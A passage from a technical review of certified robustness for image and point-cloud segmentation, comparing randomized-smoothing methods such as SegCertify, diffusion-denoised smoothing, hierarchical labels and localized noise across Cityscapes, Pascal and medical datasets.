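| 0.75 | 0.80 | 88% | 0.57 | 64% | 0.27 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 88% | 0.54 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 84% | 0.43 | 82% | 0.43 | 13% |

At half scale, doubling the noise reduced accuracy by only two points and did not reduce mean IoU. Fischer and colleagues describe the resizing as a natural denoising step. If the resizing averages each 2 × 2 block, as in Cohen and colleagues' theorem about image resolution, it reduces noise at σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.25, the level used to train the network.

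Shrinking an image cannot add information, so whatever the network labelled correctly at half scale must have been recoverable from the full-size noisy image. At σ = 0.5, the network labelled at least 86% of the pixels correctly at half scale, so at least 52 of the 54 percentage points it lost at full scale were recoverable. The fall from 88% to 34% therefore reflects this network's tolerance for unfamiliar noise much more than the limits of segmentation under noise.

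Shrinking the images also makes small objects harder to segment. Going from full to quarter scale lowered the undefended model's accuracy only from 97% to 93%, but its mean IoU from 0.81 to 0.60. Half scale is the best compromise in the table at σ = 0.5, while full scale gives the highest mean IoU at σ = 0.25. Combining the network's outputs from six scales and their mirror images did not outperform both of these scales at σ = 0.25. It gave 88% accuracy and a mean IoU of 0.57, and took 1,041 seconds per image instead of 93.

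Shrinking the images recovered less accuracy on Pascal than on Cityscapes. Accuracy at σ = 0.5 rose from 17% at full scale to 36% at half scale, still well below the 55% reached at full scale with σ = 0.25. A Pascal image has about a ninth as many pixels as a Cityscapes image, so it probably contains fewer redundant pixels to average. Some of the gap may also come from the network's poor performance on small images, since its clean accuracy fell from 53% to 47% at half scale.

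### Networks trained at the noise they face

If the mismatch between training and test noise caused the collapse, training at σ = 0.5 should prevent much of it, but Fischer and colleagues did not train an image network at that level. They did try consistency training, which Jeong and Shin proposed for classifiers, but kept the training noise at 0.25. At full scale, this raised mean IoU on Cityscapes from 0.59 to 0.63 at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, accuracy rose from 34% to 39% and mean IoU stayed at 0.06.

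Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify on 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images with DeepLabV3, a convolutional network they trained with noise similar to the σ they used for smoothing. At radius 0.17, they certified the correct class for 84.8% of pixels with σ = 0.2 and 120 noisy copies of each image, but only 38.9% with σ = 0.4 and 60 copies.

The smaller sample explains why they used the higher noise level. With 60 copies, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a radius of 0.17 unless σ is at least 0.31, and 0.4 was the next level they tried. The smaller sample does not explain the low accuracy, because both runs required an almost unanimous vote for each pixel, about 59 votes out of 60 in one and 119 out of 120 in the other.

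So heavy noise can cause a large loss of accuracy even when a network is trained on roughly the same level of noise. But the half-scale HRNet labelled 86% of pixels correctly under even heavier noise, which suggests that DeepLabV3 also failed to use much of the available information. The comparison is inexact because the networks and image sizes differ, and Massena and colleagues do not give the training noise for each run.

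*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* tests U-Net, a network common in medical imaging, on half-size photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. It states that the networks were trained on the same noise used to test them, at levels from 0.01 to 0.5. Even with matched noise, there was a trade-off between mean IoU and certified radius. At σ = 0.1, the mean IoU was 46% and the average certified radius was 0.24.

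### Point clouds

Results from segmenting point clouds, rather than images, most clearly separate training noise from prediction noise. A point cloud represents an object as a set of points on its surface, and the task is to assign each point to a part, such as the leg or seat of a chair. Fischer and colleagues used ShapeNet, a collection of computer-designed objects in 16 categories with 50 part labels. Each cloud had 2,048 points, scaled so that the farthest point was at distance 1 from the centre.

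The point-cloud experiments used networks trained at two noise levels and certified 100 objects with 1,000 noisy copies each, again at τ = 0.75. Some networks received only the positions of the points, while others also received surface normals, which show the direction the surface faces at each point. The noise changed only the positions, so the certificates do not cover changes to the normals.

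| Training noise | σ | Positions only: accuracy | Abstained | With normals: accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 62% | 32% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 57% | 23% | 74% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 44% | 67% | 21% |

Undefended models reached 90% accuracy without normals and 91% with them. Without normals, doubling the training noise lowered certified accuracy by 5 points, and then doubling σ lowered it by another 10. With normals, the drops were 4 and 7 points. The total drops of 15 and 11 points were far smaller than the 54-point drop on Cityscapes, where only σ doubled.

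At σ = 0.25, networks trained at that noise level on point clouds with positions only abstained on 32% of points, compared with 11% of pixels on Cityscapes, despite using ten times as many noisy copies and running about a thousandth as many simultaneous tests. Fischer and colleagues explain that noise on an image changes a pixel's colour but leaves it in place, whereas noise on a point cloud can move a point to a different part of the object. At σ = 0.25, a point moves by about 0.4 on average in an object of radius 1. A point from a chair leg can easily land near the seat, and its label then fluctuates. Adding surface normals helps because they still show which way the original surface faced.

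The votes on point clouds are also more evenly spread. With positions only and both noise levels at 0.25, raising τ from 0.75 to 0.95 reduced certified accuracy from 62% to 41%, even though the higher threshold used 10,000 copies. On quarter-scale Cityscapes images, the same change in threshold reduced it by one percentage point.

Fischer and colleagues also certified one of these networks against rotations by applying random rotations instead of moving each point separately. The network labelled 69% of points correctly with a guarantee for rotations of up to about 5 degrees, and 61% with a guarantee for up to about 10 degrees, although it had not been trained on rotated objects.

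### A larger radius without more noise

SegCertify's radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), so there are two ways to increase it. The experiments on four datasets allow a direct comparison. Starting from σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, one can double σ or raise τ to 0.95, which also requires more copies (500 instead of 100 in these tests). The certified accuracies were:

| Dataset | Start: R = 0.17 | Double σ: R = 0.34 | Raise τ: R = 0.41 |
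|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 89% | 41% | 86% |
| ACDC | 67% | 25% | 63% |
| Pascal Context | 57% | 15% | 53% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 58% | 31% | 53% |

Raising the threshold gave a larger radius than doubling the noise and lowered accuracy by only three to five points. This works because the votes for most pixels are nearly unanimous at σ = 0.25, but a threshold of 0.75 gives those pixels the same radius as pixels that barely pass it. Part of the difference between the two approaches arises because the network was not trained at σ = 0.5, so retraining it at that noise level might narrow the gap.

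The number of noisy copies limits the radius this approach can certify. With 500 copies of a full Cityscapes frame, even pixels that get the same label in every copy can be certified only at thresholds up to 0.958, which gives a radius of 0.43 at σ = 0.25. Certifying a much larger radius takes thousands of copies or more noise.

The two methods can also work together if the network stays accurate under the noise. At half scale, with σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 and 500 copies, Fischer and colleagues certified a radius of 0.82 on Cityscapes with 82% accuracy, a mean IoU of 0.49 and 16% abstention. Running the same network at full scale with σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.75 gave less than half that radius, and accuracy was 48 percentage points lower.

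### How large the certified changes are

Fischer and colleagues use colour values from 0 to 1, so their smallest radius, 0.1686 before rounding, equals 43 steps on the 0–255 scale. An attacker who changes k values equally can move each by up to 43/√k steps. A full Cityscapes frame has about 6.3 million values, so spreading the change evenly over all of them allows about 0.017 of a step each.

The table gives the limits for three of the Cityscapes results. The last column gives the side length of the largest square in which an attacker could change all three colour channels of every pixel by one step.

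| Radius | Spread over all values | All on one value | Square changed by one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.017 steps | 43 steps | 25 × 25 pixels |
| 0.41 | 0.042 steps | 105 steps | 61 × 61 pixels |
| 0.82 | 0.084 steps | 210 steps | 121 × 121 pixels |

Ordinary image files store values in whole steps, so they cannot represent a uniform change of 0.017 of a step. In such a file, the smallest radius covers changes to at most about 1,850 of the 6.3 million values. Two photographs of the same still scene would normally differ in more values than that. Random sensor noise with a standard deviation of one step has an ℓ2 norm about 12 times the largest radius in the table.

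Perturbations this small can still seriously harm an undefended network's segmentation. In a hand-picked Cityscapes example, Fischer and colleagues attacked an undefended HRNet with a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.16, just inside the smallest radius, and the resulting segmentation was very different from the true one. Their smoothed model is certified against every perturbation of that size on the pixels it labels.

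## Experiments that remove the noise before segmenting

Shrinking a noisy image removes some of the noise. A denoiser goes further by estimating the clean image, so that an ordinary segmentation network can label it without training on noise. Laousy and colleagues introduced this idea to certified segmentation in 2023 with DenoiseCertify, which puts a diffusion model in front of the network and leaves the rest of SegCertify unchanged.

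### A diffusion model inside the certificate

A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many strengths, which are numbered as timesteps. At each timestep, its input should be √β times the clean image plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 − β. β falls from almost 1 at the first timestep towards 0 at the last.

Smoothing produces a different mixture, the full image plus noise with variance σ². Multiplying this by √β gives the right share of the image and noise with variance βσ². The two mixtures agree when βσ² equals 1 − β, or

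(1 − β)/β = σ².

For σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25, so β = 1/1.25 = 0.8. Multiplying the noisy image by √0.8, or about 0.894, reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.447. Its variance is then 0.2, which matches the model's noise variance at β = 0.8. On the standard linear schedule of 1,000 timesteps, this occurs at about timestep 145.

The procedure for each noisy copy is:

1. Add Gaussian noise at level σ to the image.
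2. Multiply the result by √β and look up the matching timestep.
3. Run the denoiser once to estimate the clean image.
4. Segment the estimate and record one vote for each pixel.

SegCertify then counts the votes and tests each pixel as before. The denoiser and segmentation network together act as the base model, so the guarantee still holds and the certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(τ). The proof does not require the denoised image to resemble the original, so a bad denoiser can cause wrong labels and abstentions but cannot invalidate a certificate. The base model may even be random, as Fischer and colleagues point out, so the denoiser can add noise of its own. The timestep depends only on σ and is therefore the same for every image, which avoids the flaw in choosing a separate noise level for each image.

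A possible error in matching the noise levels casts some doubt on the published radii. The diffusion model takes colour values from −1 to 1, while researchers usually state radii for values from 0 to 1. Stretching the range doubles the noise, so σ = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale corresponds to β = 0.5, not 0.8. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) halve their radii to correct for this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, the classifier study that introduced the method. Laousy and colleagues describe no such correction. They count 258 denoising steps for σ = 1, and the standard schedule reaches β = 0.5 at that step, so they seem to have applied the formula without converting the scale.

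If they added the noise on the −1 to 1 scale, their radii on the usual 0–1 scale should be half the stated size. If they added it on the 0–1 scale, the radii are right, but the denoiser received inputs that did not match its setting, so the results understate what it can do. The figures below use the published radii.

### Results on Cityscapes and Pascal Context

Laousy and colleagues used the same images, threshold and number of noisy copies as Fischer and colleagues. Their denoiser was a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters, trained on ImageNet. They paired it with the HRNet that Fischer and colleagues had trained on noise, and with a ViT-Adapter, a transformer of about 570 million parameters trained only on clean images.

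| Network after the denoiser | σ | Radius | Cityscapes: accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained | Pascal: accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained HRNet | 0.25 | 0.17 | 70% | 0.32 | 26% | 47% | 0.17 | 27% |
| Noise-trained HRNet | 0.5 | 0.34 | 55% | 0.21 | 41% | 42% | 0.15 | 46% |
| Noise-trained HRNet | 1 | 0.67 | 36% | 0.09 | 60% | 15% | 0.04 | 77% |
| Transformer | 0 | none | 94% | 0.67 | 0% | 85% | 0.58 | 0% |
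| Transformer | 0.25 | 0.17 | 77% | 0.41 | 24% | 67% | 0.48 | 28% |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 0.34 | 65% | 0.28 | 36% | 54% | 0.32 | 40% |
| Transformer | 1 | 0.67 | 47% | 0.15 | 53% | 28% | 0.15 | 62% |

Accuracy still falls as the noise increases, but less sharply than with SegCertify at full scale, where it drops to 34% on Cityscapes and 17% on Pascal at σ = 0.5.

The denoised transformer also certifies few wrong labels. On Cityscapes, its accuracy and abstention rate add up to about 100% at every noise level, so it certifies wrong labels on almost no pixels. On Pascal, it does so on 5% to 10% of pixels. Full-scale SegCertify at σ = 0.5 certified wrong labels on roughly a quarter of Cityscapes pixels and two-fifths of Pascal pixels. For a system that handles missing labels better than false ones, this difference may matter more than the gain in accuracy. More sampling might also remove some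 of the abstentions.

Denoising adds a moderate amount of computation. With HRNet, certifying a Cityscapes frame took 131 seconds instead of 93.

### The headline gain of 21 points

Laousy and colleagues report that denoising raises certified accuracy by 21 points on average. The average comes from comparing the denoised transformer with full-scale SegCertify at three noise levels (σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1) on two datasets. The differences are −11, +31 and +41 points on Cityscapes and +12, +37 and +20 on Pascal. The loss is at σ = 0.25 on Cityscapes, where the transformer reached 77% and SegCertify 88%. Four of the five gains are at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, where SegCertify used a network trained at σ = 0.25.

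The comparison also changes two things at once, adding a denoiser and replacing the segmentation network with a transformer. When both methods use the noise-trained HRNet, the average gain is 9.5 points, and the transformer accounts for the rest of the improvement.

SegCertify at half scale is a stronger baseline at high noise. For σ = 0.5, the results are:

| Method | Cityscapes: accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained | Pascal: accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained |
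|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, half scale | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 36% | 0.10 | 21% |
| Denoiser and transformer | 65% | 0.28 | 36% | 54% | 0.32 | 40% |

On Cityscapes, the supposed improvement becomes a loss of 21 points. SegCertify also does better there at larger radii. At σ = 1, the denoised transformer certified 47% of pixels at radius 0.67, while SegCertify at quarter scale certified 77% at radius 0.82. (It used σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 and 500 copies.)

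On Pascal, denoising still leads by 18 points, and its mean IoU is three times as high. But this lead may also depend on the settings. In the tests on four datasets described earlier, SegCertify reached 53% on Pascal at a radius of 0.41 by keeping σ at 0.25 and raising the threshold to 0.95. That nearly matches the denoised transformer's 54% at a radius of 0.34, though on different images and with five times as many copies. A fair comparison would raise the threshold for the denoised model too.

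### The same network with and without a denoiser

The clearest test of denoising holds the architecture and image scale fixed. Laousy and colleagues ran an ordinary HRNet, which had never trained on noise, with and without the denoiser at three scales. The table sets their certified accuracies beside those of the noise-trained HRNet without a denoiser. (Fischer and colleagues did not test σ = 1.)

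| Scale | σ | Cityscapes: ordinary | Ordinary, denoised | Noise-trained | Pascal: ordinary | Ordinary, denoised | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 18% | 58% | 88% | 31% | 47% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 17% | 42% | 34% | 8% | 36% | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 24% | 6% | 1% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 48% | 74% | 88% | 34% | 56% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 60% | 86% | 12% | 43% | 36% |
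| 0.5 | 1 | 17% | 32% | – | 3% | 12% | – |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 34% | 78% | 84% | 18% | 45% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 18% | 68% | 82% | 7% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 18% | 46% | – | 2% | 11% | – |

The denoiser helps the ordinary network in every row, often by 40 points or more on Cityscapes, which is a large improvement for someone who cannot retrain a network. Whether retraining on noise works better than denoising depends on the dataset. Retraining is better by 6 to 26 points on shrunken Cityscapes images, but denoising is better by 7 to 14 points on shrunken Pascal images.

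The loss of accuracy from training with noise probably explains much of this difference. Such training lowered HRNet's accuracy on clean images by 6 points on Cityscapes and by 24 on Pascal. Denoising avoids this loss, so it can help more on Pascal.

In the full-scale experiments by Laousy and colleagues, when both networks were used with the denoiser, the noise-trained HRNet matched the ordinary one in one of six comparisons and beat it in the other five, by as much as 13 points. These results do not support their claim that ordinary networks suit the method perfectly and that robust training is no longer necessary. Denoised images evidently still differ enough from clean ones for some tolerance of damaged images to be useful.

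### A denoiser that works at 256 × 256

The off-the-shelf diffusion model accepts only images of 256 × 256 pixels. Laousy and colleagues shrink each image to that size, denoise it and enlarge the result for the segmentation network. They call this the main limitation of their method.

Each denoised pixel then represents a block of a Cityscapes frame 4 pixels high and 8 wide, because the frame is twice as wide as it is high. A pole three pixels wide covers less than half the width of one denoised pixel, and enlarging the image later cannot recover the pole's exact edges. The 480 × 480 Pascal images lose much less detail, because each denoised pixel represents between three and four original pixels.

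Consistent with this explanation, the ordinary HRNet did best at quarter scale (256 × 512 pixels) on Cityscapes and, for the two lower noise levels, at half scale (240 × 240) on Pascal. Both sizes are close to the denoiser's own resolution, and a larger input would only be a blurrier enlargement of the denoised image.

The denoiser also seems to limit how much a better segmentation network can help, because a network can't label detail that the denoiser has already removed. At full scale on Cityscapes, the transformer beat the ordinary HRNet by 19 to 23 points, and Laousy and colleagues conclude that stronger transformers might raise certified accuracy further. But the ordinary HRNet at quarter scale reached 78%, 68% and 46% at the three noise levels, almost the same as the full-scale transformer's 77%, 65% and 47%.

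Shrinking the image may also make the timestep wrong for the noise that remains. The algorithm adds noise first and computes the timestep from σ alone, but shrinking the noisy image averages some of the noise away. A full average over 32 pixels would reduce σ = 0.5 to about 0.09. The denoiser would then treat a nearly clean image as a very noisy one and smooth out real detail. The size of this effect depends on the resizing method, but the possible mismatch is another reason to think a denoiser at full resolution could do better.

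### One step or many

Diffusion models normally generate an image over many steps. At each step, the model estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current image and adds a little fresh noise. DenoiseCertify stops after the first estimate. Laousy and colleagues compared the two approaches using the transformer:

| σ | Cityscapes: one step | Many steps | Pascal: one step | Many steps |
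|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 52% | 54% | 46% |
| 1 | 47% | 29% | 28% | 14% |

A single denoising step works better than the full denoising process in every case, and the gap widens as the noise increases. It also requires far less computation at σ = 1, where the full process takes 258 steps for each noisy copy.

Denoisers are usually trained to minimise squared error, so the best single estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If the noise leaves three neighbouring positions equally likely for an edge between black and white, the average replaces the sharp edge with two grey pixels, at one third and two thirds of full brightness. A small object with a 30% chance of being there appears at 30% of its contrast.

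The many-step process produces a sharp version of one possible image, whether or not it is correct. In a Pascal photograph at σ = 1, it removed a flower pot and a person reading, and changed the shape of the furniture. Carlini and colleagues saw the same behaviour with classifiers, where one-step images were blurry but mostly faithful to the original, while many-step images looked realistic but sometimes showed something else.

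Using more denoising steps doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy if the steps add no fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler that runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73%. Laousy and colleagues did not test it for segmentation, where it would require 35 times as many denoiser runs.

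### Medical images

Denoising looks more successful on medical images, at least for large organs. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method to certify segmentations of images from five public datasets. Three contain chest X-rays: JSRT (247 images), Montgomery (138) and Shenzhen (662). The other two contain 2,694 photographs of skin lesions and 612 colonoscopy images, respectively. The tests used a fifth of each dataset, with 100 noisy copies per image and τ = 0.75.

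The main score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. The certified version leaves "abstain" out of the classes, as the mean IoU in the earlier experiments does. With ResUNet++, a convolutional network trained only on clean images, the certified Dice scores were:

| σ | JSRT: lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Montgomery: lungs | Shenzhen: lungs | Skin lesions |
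|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Abstention ranged from 1% to 12%. Lungs and hearts are large and have similar shapes and positions across patients, so a network can find them in a blurred image. Clavicles are thin, and their score fell by almost two-thirds between the lowest and highest noise levels. Laousy and colleagues also found that boundaries, such as the edge of a skin lesion, became less sharp after denoising.

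SegCertify was slightly better on JSRT at σ = 0.25, with a Dice score of 0.83 on clavicles, but scored close to zero on all three structures at σ = 1. On skin lesions, it scored 0.79, 0.41 and 0.00 at the three noise levels. As on street scenes, its networks had trained only at σ = 0.25, which probably explains part of the gap at heavier noise. Colonoscopy was harder for both methods. In one comparison, the score was 0.45 with denoising and 0.15 without it.

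Denoising did not work equally well for every network. On the Shenzhen lungs, U-Net and ResUNet++ stayed near 0.9, but DeepLabV2, another convolutional network, fell from 0.80 at σ = 0.25 to 0.34 and 0.04 at the higher noise levels. DeepLabV2 abstained on no more than 15% of pixels, so most of its failures were pixels it consistently mislabeled under noise.

Laousy and colleagues trained a separate U-Net denoiser on JSRT X-rays for each noise level, but a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs outperformed all of them. Training on a full range of noise levels probably helped, as Carlini and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Their classifier reached 72% accuracy at σ = 0.5 with a diffusion model trained on the full range, compared with 60% with one trained only at that level.

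### What a denoiser cannot restore

The denoiser's only information about a particular image is the noisy copy. It fills in the rest from what it has learned about images in general. This works well for predictable features, such as the texture of a road or the outline of a lung, but badly for the presence of a distant pedestrian or the exact position of a kerb.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the one-step result as the clean image plus an error, which works out to

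σ × (true noise − estimated noise).

Errors in estimating the noise therefore affect the image more as σ rises. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ, both in ℓ2 norm and on a measure of perceived similarity.

Even a single denoising step can delete a large object. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested one-step denoising with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on Pascal VOC images cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. Their high-noise setting corresponds to σ = 1 on the 0–1 scale. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat and the segmentation was empty. This contradicts Laousy and colleagues' claim that the denoiser keeps all the information in a picture at σ = 1.

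High-noise denoising also reduced mean IoU on clean images, from 79% to 61% for the smallest DINOv2 model and from 77% to 63% for the largest. Very light denoising left the scores almost unchanged. The images were already small enough for the denoiser, so low resolution cannot explain the loss. Belousov and colleagues did not compute certificates.

Deletion is a particular risk for a certified system. If the denoiser replaces a boat with water in nearly every noisy copy, the votes for "water" will be almost unanimous, and SegCertify will certify the wrong label. The low rate of certified errors on Cityscapes doesn't rule this out for small objects, because a missing pedestrian may occupy only a few hundred of the image's two million pixels.

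### Untested improvements

Adapting the segmentation network to denoised images might recover some accuracy. Carlini and colleagues adapted a CIFAR-10 classifier this way and raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 56% to 64%. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise that most confuses the classifier after denoising, then trained on the resulting denoised images. This improved certified accuracy on three classification benchmarks, but they did not try it on segmentation.

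Since 2023, denoising research has mostly focused on classifiers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, starts from pure noise and guides the diffusion process towards the input over several steps, with a certificate that covers the whole sequence. Massena and colleagues reviewed certified segmentation in December 2025 and mentioned no denoising method. No certified segmentation study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a higher-resolution denoiser or pair a denoiser with a newer segmentation model. Laousy and colleagues expected a denoiser that could also enlarge images to improve their results, but the published figures still come from a denoiser that works at 256 × 256 pixels.

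## Experiments that certify a weaker claim or reshape the noise

A denoiser is meant to make the votes more decisive without changing the claim about each pixel. Other methods certify a weaker claim, such as that a pixel shows some kind of vehicle, or that an attack can change at most a tenth of the pixels, without specifying which ones. Certifying how many pixels can change also makes it worthwhile to vary the noise across the image, so that there is less of it in the area the network is labelling.

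### Coarser labels for uncertain pixels

Under noise, a pixel's votes often split between related classes. Suppose 60% of the noisy copies give "car", 38% give "truck" and 2% give "building". At a threshold of 0.75, SegCertify abstains on this pixel no matter how many copies it uses, although 98% of the votes are for vehicles. AdaptiveCertify, the algorithm proposed in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, can certify the pixel as "vehicle".

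The user first arranges the classes in a hierarchy. For Cityscapes, "bus" belongs to "vehicle", which in turn belongs to "dynamic obstacle". The algorithm then takes five steps:

1. Run the network on a small first batch of noisy copies and average the scores that it gives each class at each pixel.
2. Subtract the second-highest average score from the highest. A pixel with a large gap keeps its fine label, and one with a small gap moves to a coarser level, according to preset thresholds.
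3. Take the leading class and look up the label that contains it at the chosen level.
4. Run the network on a fresh batch, convert each predicted class to the same level, and count the votes for that label.
5. Test whether the label's true share exceeds τ, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of pixels, and abstain if the test fails.

In the example, the gap would be about 0.22 if the scores matched the votes. The Cityscapes thresholds appear to move any pixel with a gap of 0.25 or less up one level, and no pixel more than one level.

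As in CERTIFY, the test must use fresh noisy copies, because the first batch determines both the level and the label. Converting classes to coarser ones adds a step to the base model, so the classifier theorem still applies and the radius is still σΦ⁻¹(τ). Every vote for "car" is also a vote for "vehicle", so with the same noisy copies and the same correction, AdaptiveCertify never abstains on more pixels than SegCertify.

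As with SegCertify, the claim that the output cannot change within the radius is slightly too strong. Here a perturbation also changes the first batch, so a new run might choose a different level of the hierarchy. Apart from sampling errors, though, an attacker can't produce a contradictory label. Within the radius, the vehicle classes together keep more than half of the votes. Any label that passes the new test must also have more than half, so the two labels share at least one fine class. Each class has only one parent, so one of the two labels must contain the other. An attacker may therefore turn "vehicle" into "car", "dynamic obstacle" or an abstention, but not into "building".

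### Certified Information Gain

Certified accuracy would be a poor score for this method, because a system could get 100% by calling every pixel "something". The replacement, Certified Information Gain, gives less credit for broader labels. A wrong label or an abstention earns nothing. A correct certified label earns

1 − log(G)/log(K),

where K is the number of fine classes in the dataset and G is the number that the label covers. The score for an image is the average over its pixels. A fine label has G = 1 and earns full credit, so for SegCertify the score equals certified accuracy.

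Cityscapes' *dataset overview* puts six of the 19 scored classes in the vehicle group: car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. If the hierarchy follows this grouping, a correct "vehicle" label gets a score of 1 − log(6)/log(19), or 0.39. A correct "human" label, which covers only "person" and "rider", gets 0.76, and a correct label that covers both groups gets 0.29.

The formula treats all classes as equally likely and all distinctions as equally useful. Confusing a car with a truck may not matter to a braking system, but it reduces the credit as much as any other confusion within a group of six classes. The credit also depends on how many classes the dataset has. A label covering six classes gets 0.65 on COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, and less on Cityscapes, which has fewer.

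### What coarser labels recover

The table gives the change from SegCertify to AdaptiveCertify at τ = 0.75, with 100 noisy copies of each image:

| Dataset | σ = 0.25: information gain | Abstained | σ = 0.5: information gain | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.89 → 0.90 | 7% → 5% | 0.41 → 0.44 | 26% → 15% |
| ACDC | 0.67 → 0.68 | 21% → 16% | 0.25 → 0.27 | 26% → 18% |
| Pascal Context | 0.57 → 0.58 | 20% → 16% | 0.15 → 0.16 | 41% → 36% |
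| COCO-Stuff-10K | 0.58 → 0.60 | 20% → 13% | 0.31 → 0.35 | 45% → 32% |

AdaptiveCertify abstains on substantially fewer pixels than SegCertify, but its information gain is barely higher. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.5, it labels another 11% of the pixels and raises information gain by 0.03, or about 0.27 per extra pixel, given the rounding in the published totals. That is less than the 0.39 gained from a pixel correctly labelled "vehicle". Some of the new labels must therefore be very broad or wrong, or some pixels that SegCertify would have labelled finely must have received coarser labels. The published totals do not separate these effects.

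Coarser labels cannot recover most of the performance lost to heavy noise because much of the loss comes from confident mistakes. SegCertify certifies a wrong label on about a third of Cityscapes pixels at σ = 0.5. The network's top two scores are probably far apart on those pixels, so AdaptiveCertify keeps the fine label and certifies the same mistake. When σ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, SegCertify loses 0.48 of its information gain and AdaptiveCertify loses 0.46.

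The gains at low noise may also be slightly optimistic. More than 60 sets of thresholds for AdaptiveCertify were tried on Cityscapes, and the set chosen for each dataset was the one with the highest information gain on the first 100 test images at σ = 0.25. The main results cover 200 images, which for Cityscapes include those 100. This matters little for the large drops in abstention, but more for gains of 0.01 or 0.02.

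Some classes gain far more from the method than these averages. On COCO-Stuff, it raised the certified share of "toaster" pixels by 65 percentage points and the information gain for "hair drier" by 0.23. It does not help "road" in the street scenes, because the hierarchy has no broader label for that class. Near object boundaries on Cityscapes, it reduced abstention at σ = 0.25 from 19.3% to 13.7%.

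Whether a broader label is useful depends on the decision that follows. For the Cityscapes pixels classified sometimes as "building" and sometimes as "person", the only label that covers both is "obstacle". That is enough to keep a car from driving there, but not to predict whether the obstacle will move. Certifying every pixel at the coarsest level would leave the fewest abstentions, but AdaptiveCertify had higher information gain than any single level in tests on Cityscapes and ACDC.

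### Noise that grows with distance

Unlike AdaptiveCertify, *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* changes the noise, on the assumption that the best evidence about a pixel is usually close to it. The method divides the image into a grid. To label the pixels in one cell, it adds weak noise to that cell and stronger noise to cells farther away, segments the noisy copies and keeps only the votes for pixels inside the cell. It repeats this with new copies for every other cell, then joins the results into one label map.

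The noise level in each cell is

σ_min + (σ_max − σ_min) × distance/W,

where W is the number of columns and the distance is the number of grid steps, horizontal or vertical, whichever is larger. On a grid of three rows and five columns with σ_min = 0.09 and σ_max = 0.2, the cell being labelled gets noise at 0.09, its neighbours get 0.112, and a cell four columns away gets 0.178. The pattern depends on the pixel's position and not on the image's content, so an attacker cannot change it. It therefore avoids the flaw in methods that choose σ separately for each image.

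With uneven noise, a pixel has no single radius that describes its full guarantee. Its label is safe from a perturbation δ if

Σ δᵢ²/σᵢ² < Φ⁻¹(p)²,

where the sum runs over all input values, and σᵢ is the noise level at value i. If every σᵢ is the same, this reduces to the usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, the safe region is an ellipsoid, which is short in the directions with weak noise and long in those with strong noise. A change far from the pixel must be larger to threaten its label.

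### One attack on many pixels

SegCertify checks each pixel separately and counts those that an attack of a given size cannot change. This ignores that the attacker must use one perturbation against all of them. With uniform noise, accounting for this would not certify any more pixels, because every pixel's safe region is a ball around the same image. A perturbation of a given size leaves every ball with a smaller radius, whatever its direction.

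Uneven noise gives the pixels safe regions of different shapes. Suppose an image has two halves with one pixel to label in each, and p = 0.95 for both pixels. For each pixel, the noise level is 0.15 in its own half and 0.5 in the other. An attacker can threaten the left pixel with a change of ℓ2 norm 0.25 confined to the left half, where the right pixel could tolerate a change of up to 0.82. To threaten both pixels at once, the attacker must split the change between the halves, with a total norm of at least 0.33. At least one label is therefore safe against any attack with norm between 0.25 and 0.33, whereas checking the pixels separately would certify neither.

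A collective certificate extends this calculation to the whole image. It finds the way of dividing the attacker's squared ℓ2 limit across the grid that leaves the fewest pixels certified. The exact problem has a yes-or-no variable for each pixel, so solving it takes a lot of computation. The researchers instead let these variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear program. This gives the attacker more freedom than a real one would have, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the number of certified pixels. They also group pixels with similar votes, and each program then takes one to three seconds.

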